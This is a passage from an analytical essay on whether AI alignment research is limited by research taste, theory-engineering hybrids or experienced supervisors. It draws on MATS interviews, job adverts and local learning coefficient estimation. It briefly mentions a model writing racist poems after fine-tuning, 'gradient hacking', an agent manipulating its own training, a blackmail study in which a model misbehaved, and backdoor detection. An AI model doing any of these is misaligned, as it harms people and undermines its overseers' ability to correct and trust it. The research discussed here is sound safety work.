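This is a very ambitious formalization. "A concept that any mind would use" is too vague to test, but researchers can check the formal condition on a real system and prove theorems about it.

This condition may not be the right one. One reader complained that natural latents lump together things that differ in important ways, such as a particular tree and the general idea of a tree, and that Wentworth had built a general theory on too few examples. Wentworth says that the next step is wide open. So even after a theorist produces a precise definition, someone still has to judge whether it captures what mattered, as Africa argues. Wentworth expects humans to keep that job until very late, because they will need to understand the subject themselves to tell real progress by AI from plausible nonsense.

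Tsvi Benson-Tilsen goes further in *Abstract advice to researchers tackling the difficult core problems of AGI alignment* (2025). After about a decade of work on the hard problems, Benson-Tilsen thinks the field has not even learned to state them well or choose between them, so a newcomer can't look up what they are. In a reply to a reader, Benson-Tilsen compared alignment to reaching the moon from Ancient Greece, with most current work like drawing nicer sketches of the moon. Most agent foundations research, the theoretical study of what minds and agents are, is in this comparison like mathematicians playing around on a very long road to calculus. Benson-Tilsen acknowledges offering the advice without evidence or justification, so it is useful mainly as a report from someone who tried to solve these problems.

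Resolution hired a group of such theorists this year. In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team* (2026), Jeremy Gillen argues that AI developers, unlike most engineers, cannot reason precisely about situations they have never seen. His team wants to supply theory that would let people ask more precise questions about how a superintelligence will behave. But he concedes that this work is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon. This is a serious problem for a claim about bottlenecks, because the input that would help most over thirty years may be almost useless if there are only three.

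Africa and Wentworth would also fund different people. Africa wants to give more resources to senior researchers with good taste. Wentworth thinks the field's prevailing taste is a large part of the problem, and would recruit technically stronger newcomers into a mostly separate community. Advice to fund people with good taste therefore doesn't settle who judges taste.

### Too many aspiring theorists, too few good ones

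The 2024 MATS interviews count against this view. Employers already met plenty of "idea guys" with poor ideas, and funders preferred proposals within promising existing directions. yams and colleagues also saw far more aspiring Connectors applying to programs like MATS than employers wanted, and concluded that the field might be attracting too many inexperienced ones. They decided to favor Iterators in MATS's own intake, partly because Iterators with enough experience often do well in Connector-like roles.

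If that is right, training more experimenters may be the way to get more taste, since they can develop it on the job and are useful to a team from early on. Ethan Perez, the MATS report's central example of an Iterator, explained how he judges collaborators in his 2024 guide, *Tips for Empirical Alignment Research*. He put 70% of the weight on getting ideas to work quickly, including 45% on implementation speed alone. Driving the project's direction got 20%, and only half of that was for high-level direction. He thought most people could become good or great by these criteria with 6 to 18 months of deliberate practice.

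Taste could still matter a lot despite these weights, because Perez was describing people who would work with him, and he often set the direction for junior collaborators himself. A team that already has someone like Perez gains most from people who can keep up with him. Without such a person, a team might work quickly on useless research.

Practice also teaches some kinds of taste much faster than others. A researcher usually learns within days whether an experiment was well designed, but may wait a year or more to learn whether the project was worth doing. That feedback may never come on the problems Wentworth cares about. The MATS interviewees repeatedly said that to develop conceptual skills, Connectors need regular arguments with well-informed people as well as study and experiments, partly because they tend to get stuck on their first model of a problem.

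A surplus of aspiring theorists is also compatible with a shortage of good ones. Suppose 100 people want to set research directions and 5 of them have excellent judgement. An interview that passes 4 of those 5, and one in five of the rest, lets through 4 excellent people and 19 others. An employer who hires at random from those 23 will get the wrong person more than four times out of five. Turning down "idea guys" is sensible under these conditions, even if an excellent one would be worth more than any other hire. The odds would improve with a better way of telling the two groups apart, but not with twice as many applicants.

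The MATS findings fit this view. yams and colleagues write that the impact of Connectors varies widely, and that inexperienced ones contribute little while experienced ones sometimes change the direction of the field. In the late 2025 interviews, most of the technical organizations still preferred Iterators but expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years. MATS suggested that training people to set new agendas might do more good than training people to work on existing ones, and called research taste "perhaps the most essential and elusive skill".

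Resolution's founders have run into the same shortage. They say a lack of experienced researchers for founding teams is one limit on how much money the field can use, and that their own recruiting may make this worse. They don't currently plan to hire people who still need substantial mentorship, and they worry about the effect on younger researchers with their own agendas, since new ideas should be more valuable once AI can carry them out.

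## The view that people strong in both theory and engineering are the shortage

A team with good engineers and good judges of what matters can still be slow, because turning an idea into an experiment takes some of both kinds of knowledge. People who think the shortage is of researchers strong in both believe that alignment loses much of its progress at this step. They worry about theories nobody can test, experiments nobody can explain, and mistakes that go unnoticed when a theorist hands work to an engineer.

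### Theory without tests, and tests without theory

When Resolution launched, its founders wrote that several nonprofits were working on alignment theory but that none had yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. They thought automation could help but needed engineering at a scale small nonprofits struggle to reach. *Patterning* (2026), which proposes choosing training data to produce a particular internal structure in a model, acknowledges a similar gap. Its experiments worked, but it leaves open whether the method scales to frontier models and whether it makes them safer.

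Experiments without theory have the opposite problem. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) notes that practitioners have long seen machine learning as largely trial and error. Trial and error works when people can test the case they care about, but alignment researchers can't safely test a superintelligence. They have to judge whether results on today's models will carry over to it, and many more results of the same kind may not help much.

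Geoffrey Irving, Resolution's chief scientist, gave an example in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Around 2022 he worked on a DeepMind model called Sparrow, which answered factual questions and was fairly good at avoiding racist remarks. The team then trained it on some poetry. Its factual answers stayed polite, but it would readily write horrible racist poems. More training data might well have fixed the poems, but the team still wouldn't have known where to expect the next failure. Irving accepts that better models may generalize better, but he doesn't want to rely on that.

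When a theorist and an engineer share the work, both can miss a mistake because only the theorist knows which approximations are safe and only the engineer knows which ones the code makes. This can happen with the local learning coefficient, a theoretical quantity that researchers have to estimate in real networks.

### A quantity that is easy to define and hard to measure

The local learning coefficient measures, roughly, how tightly a trained network's performance pins down its weights. It is low when the weights could change in many ways without making the network worse. It comes from singular learning theory, a branch of mathematical statistics that Sumio Watanabe developed. In 2025, Timaeus planned to investigate using it to measure how easily someone could undo a model's safety training, and to detect backdoors, hidden behaviours that a particular input triggers. *Stagewise Reinforcement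 Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape* (2026) extends the theory to reinforcement learning, and *Patterning* suggests that this could help explain when training favours a misaligned policy.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, defined the quantity in terms of volume. Take the trained weights w\*, and let V(ε) be the volume of nearby weight settings whose loss (the error that training tries to reduce) is within ε of the loss at w\*. In the simplest case, as ε shrinks,

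V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and λ is the local learning coefficient. Suppose a model has two weights and its loss is w₁² + w₂², an ordinary round bowl. Then λ = 1, and cutting ε to a sixteenth also cuts the area to a sixteenth. If the loss is w₁²w₂⁴ instead, λ = 1/4, and the same cut only halves the area. A model like that has much more room to change its weights, so it counts as simpler even though it has just as many of them.

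So far this is pure theory. To calculate λ this way, someone would need to evaluate an integral over every weight setting in a small ball around w\*, which is hopeless for a real network. Lau and colleagues replaced the edge of the ball with a soft pull towards w\*, and the integral with an average over samples. Their estimate is

λ̂ = (n / log n) × (average of L(w) − L(w\*))

where L is the loss, n is the number of training examples, and the average runs over the sampled weights w. In effect, the computer jiggles the weights and records how much worse the network gets. At each step it moves the weights slightly downhill on a small batch of data, adds random noise, and pulls them back towards w\* with strength γ.

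After so many substitutions, the team needed to check that the result still reflected λ. Nobody knows the true value for most networks, but a recent theorem gives it exactly for deep linear networks, which just multiply their input by several matrices in a row. The estimates were accurate on these networks up to 100 million parameters. For an ordinary image classifier, Lau and colleagues could only compare one estimate with another.

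### How the estimate can go wrong

The estimator has several settings, and bad ones often give a believable number. Steps that are too small don't spread the samples out enough, which makes the estimate too low, while steps that are too large cause numerical errors that raise the estimate or crash the program. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) describes another trade-off in choosing the temperature, which controls how strongly the samples favour low loss. If they favour it too weakly, they can cross into a different valley of the loss, and the estimate is no longer local.

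Suppose an engineer with no background in the theory gets a negative estimate, which can't be the true value. This often means that the samples have moved to somewhere with a lower loss than w\*. The engineer could prevent that by raising γ, but Lau and colleagues warn that too large a γ overwhelms the signal from the loss. The samples would then mostly reflect the pull toward w\*, so the estimate would look more plausible but be less informative about the loss.

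Written instructions help, and Lau and colleagues provide some in an appendix, but one instruction seems to be backwards. They recommend monitoring an acceptance rate, which falls as numerical errors grow, and keeping it between 0.9 and 0.95. Larger steps cause larger errors, so someone whose rate is too low should take smaller steps, but the appendix says to increase the step size. Readers will spot the mistake immediately if they understand why the rate falls. Otherwise they will follow the instruction and make the problem worse, at least for a while.

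Theorists can go wrong here too. Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025), in *From Global to Local*, point out that the usual proofs that such samplers work assume the slope of the loss doesn't grow too quickly. In a deep linear network with N layers, the loss is a polynomial of degree 2N, so with two or more layers the slope grows too fast for the proofs to apply. Other researchers have proved that one simple sampler diverges under such conditions. A theorist might reasonably have given up at this point, but Hitchcock and Hoogland tested five samplers on networks with known answers. They found that the samplers could recover useful information about the area near w\* and that one worked best. Why the samplers work is still an open theoretical problem.

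None of this settled whether the method works on larger language models. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) had already applied it to Pythia, a family of open language models, at up to 6.9 billion parameters. *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale* (Ji, Wang and Sun, 2026) checked the sampler's behavior on Pythia-1B. Under standard settings, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the samples weren't near the trained model. With a pull strong enough to prevent this, the samples reflected only the pull. The engineer with the negative estimate also sampled too far from the trained model, but at this scale neither a weak nor a strong pull worked.

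The fix required both theory and code. Ji and colleagues defined a region in which the model's predictions barely change, sampled only inside it, and used the same samples to calculate how much of each estimate came from ordinary curvature (how steeply the loss rises in each direction). They did this for 144 parts of the model at 154 points in training, on a bracket-matching task. Inside the region, curvature accounted for nearly all of each estimate. At one setting, the correction for what curvature misses was about 0.03% of the estimate.

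That is a bit awkward for singular learning theory, which is supposed to describe what curvature alone misses. But the old estimates from the wandering sampler tracked how the model learned one part of bracket matching, and none of the local measurements did. Someone now has to work out what that sampler was detecting, which is as much a mathematical question as a practical one.

Much of this work still doesn't need a hybrid.

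| Step | Skills needed |
|---|---|
| Prove how the volume shrinks with the tolerance | Theory |
| Replace the exact integral with something a computer can sample | Both, because each shortcut may break an assumption of the proof |
| Make the sampler run fast on a large model | Mostly engineering |
| Build a test with a known answer | Both, because only the theory shows which networks have one |
| Decide whether an odd estimate comes from a bug, a bad setting or the theory | Both |

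### How rare hybrids would be

If 10% of candidates are good enough at theory, 10% are good enough at engineering, and the two skills are unrelated, then only 1% are good enough at both.

In practice the skills are probably related, since general ability and a mathematical education help with both. If ρ is the correlation between clearing one bar and clearing the other, the share of candidates who clear both is

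0.1² + ρ × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.01 + 0.09ρ

A correlation of 0.3 raises this to 3.7%, or 37 people in 1,000. Nobody knows the real correlation among alignment candidates. It could even be slightly negative, because time spent on proofs leaves less time for code.

How good a hybrid has to be at each skill matters at least as much. If they have to be in the top 10% at either skill but only the top 30% at the other, 5% of candidates qualify even when the skills are unrelated. The lower standard often seems to be enough. The engineer with the negative estimate needed to know what the pull was for, but didn't need to be able to prove a theorem about volumes.

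Hybrids can also be rare without being the bottleneck. If the skills are unrelated, the same 1,000 candidates include 10 hybrids, 90 people who are good enough only at theory, and 90 who are good enough only at engineering. Those specialists could form 90 pairs. If a pair can do a hybrid's work, employers should mostly hire pairs.

### Whether two specialists can do the same job

Organizations that depend on combining theory with engineering mostly hire specialists. In 2025, Timaeus advertised separate jobs for scientists and engineers. The engineers would build infrastructure and "translate theoretical insights into empirical research tools", and neither job required in-depth knowledge of singular learning theory. But the scientists needed strong mathematics and had to run experiments on models with up to billions of parameters, so Timaeus still wanted scientists with some ability in both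 theory and engineering.

Resolution also recruits specialists. In *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, it invites theorists to apply for scientist jobs, and empiricists and engineers to apply for either scientist or engineer jobs, and plans for them to work closely together in teams. Its 2026 advert *Research Scientist, Philosophy Program* lists the ability to design or run experiments as only a bonus, although the job involves connecting philosophical analysis to experiments. Resolution also wants some engineers to work inside its research programs on "theory-to-empirical translation", according to the Effective Altruism Opportunities Board's *Research Engineer* listing. In-person salaries for both the engineers and the philosophers range from $236,000 to $930,000, depending on level.

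Resolution has more reason than most to wait for researchers strong in both theory and engineering, because its founders want theory and experiments to check each other, so that a false result has to pass two different tests. They still chose to put specialists in the same building, which is decent evidence that they think a theorist and an engineer can do the job together. But they also want engineers who translate theory into experiments, which suggests that a pair isn't enough if neither person understands the other's work.

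The history of AI debate is an example of a pair that worked. Irving told 80,000 Hours that he had hired Beth Barnes at OpenAI, where she ran debates between people about physics problems. The judges hadn't seen the background to the problems, so they had to rely on the debaters. Barnes quickly found flaws in the setup, fixed them and tried again, until she reached one that nobody could fix. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that was wrong somewhere, because neither debater could find the error. Irving said the problem is easy to model theoretically now that people know about it, but it still has no good solution.

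A theorist working alone might have taken much longer to find this. Two people found it, which supports the objection to the hybrid view. But Barnes herself changed the setup between rounds, which would have been hard without a good understanding of why debate was supposed to work.

How much time a pair loses probably depends on how often the work moves between theory and experiment. Suppose a project needs 20 rounds of changing the idea and rerunning the experiment, and a hybrid takes a day for each round. If two specialists need an extra day per round to explain things to each other, they take 40 days instead of 20. On a project with two rounds, they lose only two days. Resolution makes a similar argument for bringing its research areas together, since groups that exchange ideas every six months won't get many exchanges if superintelligence is a few years away.

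The objection is mostly right about projects where someone can settle the theory first and build afterwards. It is weaker for exploratory work, such as work on the local learning coefficient, where people may get a strange number and have to return to the mathematics several times a week. Even there, a theorist and an engineer can usually manage together if at least one of them meets the lower standard in the other's field. A shortage of people like that would be real, but much milder than a shortage of people who excel at both. A good engineer could probably learn enough theory for one project in months.

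AI tools may be able to replace the second member of the pair. *Noise-Debiased Thermodynamic Variance for Local Learning Coefficient Probes* (2026) has a single author, who used AI tools to help with the proofs, the experimental design and the software. The author reviewed all of it, which still takes some knowledge of both theory and engineering.

### What the labs mean by "scientist"

People often cite frontier labs first as employers who want researchers strong in both theory and engineering. Anthropic tells applicants in its *Research Engineer / Scientist, Alignment Science* advert, "You could describe yourself as both a scientist and an engineer." The requirements are mostly about engineering, though. Anthropic asks for significant software, machine learning or research engineering experience, some experience of empirical AI research and some familiarity with technical AI safety. Experience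 with large shared codebases is a plus, and Anthropic conducts all interviews in Python.

The sample projects include training models to get around the company's own safety techniques, writing scripts that produce evaluation questions, and running reinforcement learning experiments on debate. Others had already worked out the theory of debate, so the job is to test whether it works. The advert describes AI research as an empirical science with much in common with physics and biology. It uses "scientist" to mean someone who designs and interprets experiments, and it doesn't mention theory or mathematics. In MATS's terms, the advert is for an Iterator who can write good software.

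A newer copy of the job posting from Anthropic has almost the same text, but the salary range has risen from $315,000–340,000 to $350,000–500,000. The increase may show that people strong in both theory and engineering are hard to find, or just that AI companies now compete harder for all technical staff.

OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment* advert comes closer to describing a hybrid. The role is for someone who can start from an ambiguous question about a model's behaviour, form a hypothesis, build and run the experiment, and decide what the evidence supports, which includes formalization as well as execution. The advert also lists strong engineering skills and a deep understanding of the science behind alignment techniques.

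Google DeepMind tests theory more directly. In early 2025, it advertised separate scientist and engineer jobs on its AGI safety and alignment team, and planned to hire mostly engineers at first. It said in the post that people were by far the team's biggest bottleneck, and estimated that a modest percentage increase in people would do about ten times as much good as the same percentage increase in computing power. We can learn little from this about which people the team lacked.

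According to the same post, the team would look for the ability to reason about AI systems that nobody has built yet. One example was whether a helpful AI agent that learned about its own training would "gradient hack", which means manipulating how training changes it. The question is too vague to have a correct answer, and the interviewers wanted to see how a candidate would handle that. This is theory in the form of careful argument, and the post didn't limit it to scientists. Google DeepMind therefore seems to have wanted some theory from its engineers even when it kept the two jobs separate.

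By July 2026 the team had a single role, "member of technical staff", although Farquhar and Shah expected some people to lean towards engineering and others towards science. They also wrote that conceptual arguments about future AI tend to drive the team's work more than they do at other labs. The single role may be a move towards hybrids. But coding agents, which the team now expects applicants to use, make it easier for a scientist to do an engineer's job, so a lab could merge the two roles without needing anyone to know more theory than before.

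The Google DeepMind and OpenAI job descriptions fit the mix of Connector and Iterator that MATS heard labs now want, if "theory" means careful argument. None of the three labs asks applicants to prove theorems, so a lab could fill all these jobs without hiring anyone who could have derived the local learning coefficient.

### What 3,654 job postings can show

The 80,000 Hours job board had 3,654 AI safety and security postings between March 2023 and March 2026, a much larger sample than the job adverts from three companies. Each posting has one or more tags for the main skills it requires. The research tag appears on 1,571 postings, the software engineering tag on 758, and both on 362. If the two tags were unrelated, about 1,571 × 758 / 3,654 ≈ 326 postings would have both. At AI labs, 111 of 645 postings have both, compared with about 94 by chance.

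| Postings | Research | Software engineering | Both | Both, expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole job board (3,654) | 1,571 | 758 | 362 | 326 |
| AI labs (645) | 239 | 253 | 111 | 94 |

Employers therefore ask for research and software engineering together only slightly more often than chance would predict, by about 11% overall and 18% at the labs. By comparison, information security and software engineering appear together on 231 postings across the whole board, about 63% more than the roughly 142 expected by chance.

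Even the small excess is hard to interpret. Many jobs in law, finance or operations need neither research nor software engineering, which makes the two tags look more closely related than they are among technical jobs. But the average posting has fewer than two tags, so a job that needs both skills may carry only one of the two tags.

The tags also can't be used to identify fluency in theory, because none of them stands for theory or mathematics. The research tag covers both policy research and technical work, and it appears with the policy tag on 414 postings, more than with the software engineering tag. A philosopher who studies what honesty means for an AI model and an engineer who runs experiments on jailbreaks could both have jobs with the research tag, and the engineer's job could also have the software engineering tag without requiring any theory.

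## The view that experienced supervisors are the shortage

An organization may turn down a promising engineer or theorist because nobody there has time to direct their work. People who think supervisors are the shortage believe this happens across much of the field. In their view, the argument over which kind of researcher to train is mostly about juniors, and the field already has more good juniors than its senior people can guide.

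### What employers told MATS in late 2025

The main evidence is 23 interviews that John Teichman of MATS conducted in the last quarter of 2025, mostly with team leads, program leads, founders and hiring managers. The interviewees worked at AI labs, nonprofits, safety companies, think tanks, funders and government bodies, and most of the discussion was about technical work. His report gives overall impressions and almost no counts, so readers can't tell how many of the 23 made any particular point.

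Teichman found that a major bottleneck for technical organizations, even those with money to hire, was a lack of senior people who could supervise and mentor others. Many talented juniors were arriving, but each senior researcher can mentor only a few before the mentoring gets worse. The organizations also worried that growing too quickly would overwhelm their existing staff.

An organization short of experienced supervisors can't train new hires, so it usually looks for experienced researchers who can set an agenda and contribute on their own right away. It rejects candidates who would be excellent after six months of help, even if it has the money to pay them.

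In 2024, MATS found that the complaint about missing research leadership was true mostly at mid-sized organizations. By late 2025 it seems to have spread, although Teichman didn't set out to measure the change. Still, some large, established organizations clearly had the capacity to take on more people but were stopped by internal headcount rules, so more supervisors wouldn't help them.

### Why employers rely on personal references

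When supervision is scarce, a bad hire does a lot of damage by using up supervisors' time that a better hire could have had. Employers therefore rely on the evidence they trust most, which MATS found was having worked with the candidate or hearing a strong endorsement from a colleague whose judgement they knew. They found either more informative than credentials, interviews or even publications. That makes sense, since it's hard to tell from a paper how much help its first author needed. Ordinary academic references were nearly useless to these employers because "every professor says their students are brilliant".

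Fellowships matter because they let a senior researcher watch someone work for months and then write a reference that employers trust. Ryan Kidd of MATS told Jacob Haimes on the podcast *Into AI Safety* that references from top advisors were one reason many of the program's alumni had done well.

Employers most want to know whether a candidate can work independently, but some told Teichman that a three-month fellowship was often too short to distinguish independent people from those who do well only under close supervision. Others wanted trials of only four weeks, which would let them screen four or five times as many candidates but produce less research. MATS suggested that mentors fill in a standard evaluation of each fellow's taste, speed, communication and independence.

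A standard form would make references easier to compare, but they would still have to come from the same small group of senior people. A junior researcher who has never worked with one of them can't get a reference, and also misses the supervision that would have taught them to work independently.

This limits how fast the field can grow. Suppose it has 100 supervisors with five juniors each, and a fifth of those juniors become supervisors within three years. If nobody leaves, the field then has 200 supervisors and room for 1,000 juniors, twice as many as before. Interest in joining can grow much faster. Kairos (2026), a nonprofit that runs training programs, reported that applications to its research program SPAR had risen from 2,400 to 6,000 in six months. Many of the extra applications were weak, but Kairos said the number of good ones had also grown, though more slowly.

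Job adverts also favor experience. AIS Hiring Snapshot's *The entry-level cliff in AI safety hiring* (2026) examined 69 jobs that eight safety organizations were advertising on June 17, 2026. It classed 46% as explicitly senior based on their titles, and only 6%, or about four jobs, as open to people early in their careers. The sample is small, and some of the senior jobs, such as chief of staff, needn't involve supervising research.

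### Which researchers they still wanted

Most technical organizations still preferred Iterators, perhaps partly because supervision is scarce. An Iterator who joins an established agenda already knows roughly what to work on, so a senior person has less to decide for them.

Frontier labs split their safety work into research jobs, where people explore and test new ideas, and product jobs like those Shah described at Google DeepMind. MATS learned that the labs fill most of the product jobs with their existing engineers, who know the company's systems and have years of industry experience. Nobody can practise this work outside a frontier lab. Fellows from outside programs have a better chance at the research jobs, especially if they have a specialty such as evaluating language models.

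When a lab says it needs engineers to get safety work into its models, it mostly means senior engineers. A program that trains graduates to code well won't produce them, at least not quickly. MATS suggested having fellows practise on a large shared codebase, where they would have to learn the existing infrastructure and coordinate with other people.

In the 2024 interviews, predictions about future needs followed no consistent pattern. By late 2025, most technical organizations agreed that Connectors would become more valuable, because they expected AI to take over more of the daily work of running experiments. They also wanted more Amplifiers to manage projects across organizations.

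The labs want a mix of Connector and Iterator for the same reason. According to Teichman, they admitted that AI would largely replace an Iterator's skills within a few years. Some interviewees also suggested that new agendas combined with automated research might speed up the whole field. When a reader worried that the predicted jobs for Connectors and Amplifiers might never appear, Teichman called such predictions "directionally correct, but subject to change" and proposed checking again in two years.

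That mix seems to describe a hybrid researcher, but it also describes someone who can choose a question, run the experiments and decide what to do next without supervision. An employer short of supervisors would want such a person even if it had no particular interest in theory.

### Other surveys agree only in part

BlueDot, which runs introductory courses on AI safety, heard much the same from more than ten hiring managers in research, policy and communications. *We asked 10+ AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports that they mainly struggled to find people who could own and lead work independently and who cared deeply about AI risk. It describes a typical research lead as someone who chooses the question and the method, organizes the work and explains the results, and a typical engineering lead as someone who can also help a junior colleague fix a tricky bug.

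These organizations had fewer than 50 staff and couldn't match the salaries of big technology companies. They would accept a strong record from outside AI safety, because few people have five years of experience within it. This could increase the supply of supervisors, since a good engineering manager from another industry might qualify. BlueDot's finding is consistent with a shortage of supervisors but doesn't establish one, because most employers would prefer someone who can work independently over someone who needs help, whatever they were short of.

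A survey of 38 leaders of AI safety organizations fits this view less well. *What 38 AI Safety Hiring Managers Told Us They're Looking For* (Conor Barnes, 2025) lists the people they found hardest to hire: great chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who know about AI. Senior researchers aren't on the list. Several respondents also said one to three years of building relevant skills, plus a BlueDot course or a fellowship, could be enough to get hired.

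They made an exception for technical research jobs, so the survey doesn't contradict Teichman directly. It also covered organizations working on AI policy, which explains some of the list. Still, a chief of staff takes over some of a senior leader's work, so an organization whose leaders have too little time might reasonably prefer hiring one to hiring another researcher.

The most direct challenge comes from Kairos and Constellation, a Berkeley research center, which argued in April 2026 that the field's tightest constraint was a shortage of generalists, such as program managers, operations staff, recruiters and founders. Research jobs at organizations they knew often drew dozens of qualified applicants. Other jobs might draw hundreds of applications, but only zero to five from people who met the core requirements. Kairos and Constellation made this argument in a post announcing a program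 to train generalists, but their claim is specific enough for other employers to check against their own hiring.

If they are right, juniors are plentiful only in research. Their view may still be close to the supervisor view, because many of the missing generalists would manage researchers or run the organizations that employ them.

### Counting the juniors

Żurek's *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (2026) reviewed about three years of public writing on hiring in the field. She reported that research fellowships would produce 2,000 to 2,500 fellows in 2026 and that many accepted fewer than 3% of applicants. She concluded that the field was good at bringing in young researchers but short of senior ones to mentor them, and that research managers were especially hard to find. As she noted, much of her evidence came from MATS and Kidd, so her conclusion adds less to Teichman's than it might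 seem.

The number of new people ready for a full-time technical job is a good deal lower than 2,000. Kairos and Constellation gave the same range, based on a projection for 20 programs that used public and private information and actual figures through late 2024. The list includes policy fellowships as well as technical ones. It also includes both SPAR and MATS, and people often do SPAR before MATS, so someone who did both in one year would count twice. SPAR alone expected to accept well over 500 people in its latest round. Even so, the number ready for a technical job is probably still large for a field with only a few thousand researchers.

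MATS says that 80% of its fellows from before 2025 went on to work on AI safety, and that 10% founded an organization. Żurek doubts that other programs do much better, and thinks some do worse, especially short or remote ones. Even so, the MATS figure is hard to reconcile with the claim that the field can barely absorb juniors. The most likely explanation is that MATS fellows have sought-after references, and that people from less famous programs have a harder time finding work.

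Żurek also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, despite rejecting nearly everyone who applies. This counts against the supervisor view, because programs limited only by mentors' time should fill every place. The programs may not find enough applicants who meet their standards, in which case good juniors are scarcer than one would guess from the number of applications. They may also be missing good people, since reviewers with thousands of applications can't spend long on each.

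People also disagree about how long it takes to develop a junior researcher. Kairos used to estimate that its best participants would need one to three years to start having an impact, but now estimates about five to nine months and has become keener on supporting people early in their careers. It attributes the change mainly to a greater sense of urgency, with people leaving university or well-paid jobs to start sooner. The estimate covers only the most promising participants, perhaps the top tenth in SPAR's case, and Kairos is judging its own programs. The estimate also does not cover how long those people need before they can supervise others.

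### What one more manager is worth

The case for hiring managers is that each one lets an organization hire several other people. In a 2024 discussion of the report by yams and colleagues, one of its authors estimated that a manager makes room for 5 to 10 more Iterators. Crediting the manager with about half of the team's output makes one manager worth 2.5 to 5 employees. The author added that this holds only if the organization could not have hired those people otherwise and can hire them once the manager arrives.

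The half figure is only a way to share the credit, because in this scenario neither the manager nor the team would get the work done alone. The bottleneck depends on how much more an organization would get done by adding one person. If ten good candidates are waiting and every current manager is fully occupied, a new manager could add the output of all ten, minus whatever they would have done elsewhere, while an eleventh candidate would add almost nothing. If nobody good is waiting, a new manager would add very little and a good candidate would add a lot. The multiplier depends heavily on whether the field has a surplus of good juniors.

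If 1,000 of this year's fellows were good enough to hire and wanted full-time research jobs, the field would need 100 to 200 more managers to employ them all, at 5 to 10 people per manager. That is a lot for a field this size, but far fewer than the 1,000 researchers. The 2024 author wanted one or two Amplifiers and 5 to 10 Iterators for each new safety team at an existing organization, but thought internal promotions would somewhat reduce the need for Amplifiers.

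Anthropic's interpretability team shows how such a shortage can arise. *Circuits Updates* (2024) reported in April that the team had 17 people and had hired 10 during 2023, so more than half of them had probably been there for less than a year and a half. The team estimated that there were perhaps 50 full-time jobs worldwide in mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out the algorithms inside AI models, so it couldn't expect to find many experienced managers in the field.

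The team member who told yams and colleagues that managers were the most important hire also quoted the team's view that its growth was "likely to be bottlenecked on management capacity". The manager role was hard to fill because the team wanted someone from a research or engineering environment who had managed people, enjoyed it, and was enthusiastic about the team's agenda. The MATS author predicted that if the problem became severe, Anthropic would relax the requirements, as Google DeepMind had done by separating people managers from research leads.

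The shortage seems to have eased. Anthropic's *Research Manager, Interpretability* listing, written after the team had published its work on Claude 3.5 Haiku, says that the team has no open manager positions but is adding engineers and scientists. A manager had been the team's most important hire in 2024, but by the time of this listing it didn't currently need one. Even a severe shortage of managers can end within a few years, because a company can promote its own staff or recruit from other industries.

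Pay doesn't suggest that managers are unusually scarce either. The listing offers $340,000 to $425,000, while Anthropic's newer advert for alignment researchers goes up to $500,000. This is weak evidence, because the adverts are for different teams and possibly from different dates. But it fits Żurek's explanation of why so few people want to lead. Żurek argues that people in most companies compete for management jobs because they bring more money and status, while AI safety researchers who become leaders take on more risk and responsibility, often for no extra reward.

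### Whether this is the taste shortage again

Research supervisors need taste to judge whether a project is worth continuing and whether a surprising result means anything, so a shortage of supervisors could just be a shortage of research taste. But much of a supervisor's week is spent on planning, hiring, performance reviews, and helping people who are stuck or unhappy, which have little to do with taste.

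80,000 Hours' *The most overlooked roles in AI safety* (2026), based on a conversation with Kidd, calls this second kind of work, research management, "a substantial bottleneck". It says that a great research manager often needn't be a great researcher. Project managers, people managers and executive coaches could do the job well if they knew something about AI safety research. Few people apply, because most who care about the subject would rather do research themselves. Kidd, who trained as a physicist, was nearly one of them, but he told Haimes that his research had involved less contact with people than he wanted. MATS was the first place he managed anyone professionally.

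Anthropic's interpretability team roughly divides supervision between a manager and a research lead. According to the job listing, the manager turns research ideas into concrete goals and oversees the team's execution, careers and hiring. The manager needs a technical background and at least two to five years of managing technical teams, but familiarity with interpretability is only a plus.

Suppose a senior researcher can spend 20 hours a week on supervision, and each junior needs 4 hours. If 1.5 of those hours require research judgement and a manager could handle the other 2.5, the researcher can supervise 5 juniors alone or 13 with a manager. The manager makes room for eight more juniors, while a second senior researcher would make room for only five. But a second manager wouldn't make room for any, because the researcher would have no time for another junior. So a team with no managers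 is short of management, and once it hires one, it may well find that it is short of research judgement too.

Some employers have found that the two kinds of supervision are hard to find in one person. Several people whom yams and colleagues interviewed at growing organizations wanted an Amplifier with strong research vision, but had noticed that candidates with vision and taste tended to be worse at collaborative skills such as compromise. They needed the collaborative skills more, so they mostly looked for those and left the research vision to their existing leaders. That works as long as the leaders have good taste and enough time to use it.

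Teichman's interviewees seem to have meant something more demanding. They were short of people who could mentor juniors, and instead hired senior researchers who could set an agenda. A project manager without research experience could take on a lot of work at such an organization but couldn't replace its mentors. In the Anthropic blackmail project, for example, a manager who only tracked goals and deadlines could have declared success when the rate fell to 3%. Someone had to see that the model might still misbehave in other situations.

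Kairos plans to hire research managers for SPAR to support its newer and less experienced mentors, which will test how much management alone can help. If those mentors mainly lack time and organization, the managers should help a great deal. But if the mentors can't yet tell a good project from a bad one, their projects will probably be better run but still not worth doing.

For the part of supervision that needs judgement, the shortage of supervisors is probably worse than the shortage of research taste. Every good research mentor has taste, but some people with excellent taste are poor teachers, and others would rather spend the time on their own research.

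## Whether employers' stated needs show what alignment research lacks

The cases for engineers and for supervisors both rely on who employers say they want to hire. People who think taste is the shortage often reply that existing employers are the wrong people to ask. Employers know who would help with the work they have already chosen, but they may not know whether that work is what alignment most needs.

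### Asking a company how many CEOs it wants

A reader of the 2024 report by yams and colleagues wrote that asking current organizations how many Connectors they need felt "a bit like asking a company how many CEOs they want". A company with a CEO doesn't want another, but that doesn't mean CEOs are unimportant or that the world has enough companies. Most small safety organizations are in a similar position. Their founder is usually a Connector with plenty of ideas to test, so they would ask for Iterators whether the field had too many Connectors or far too few.

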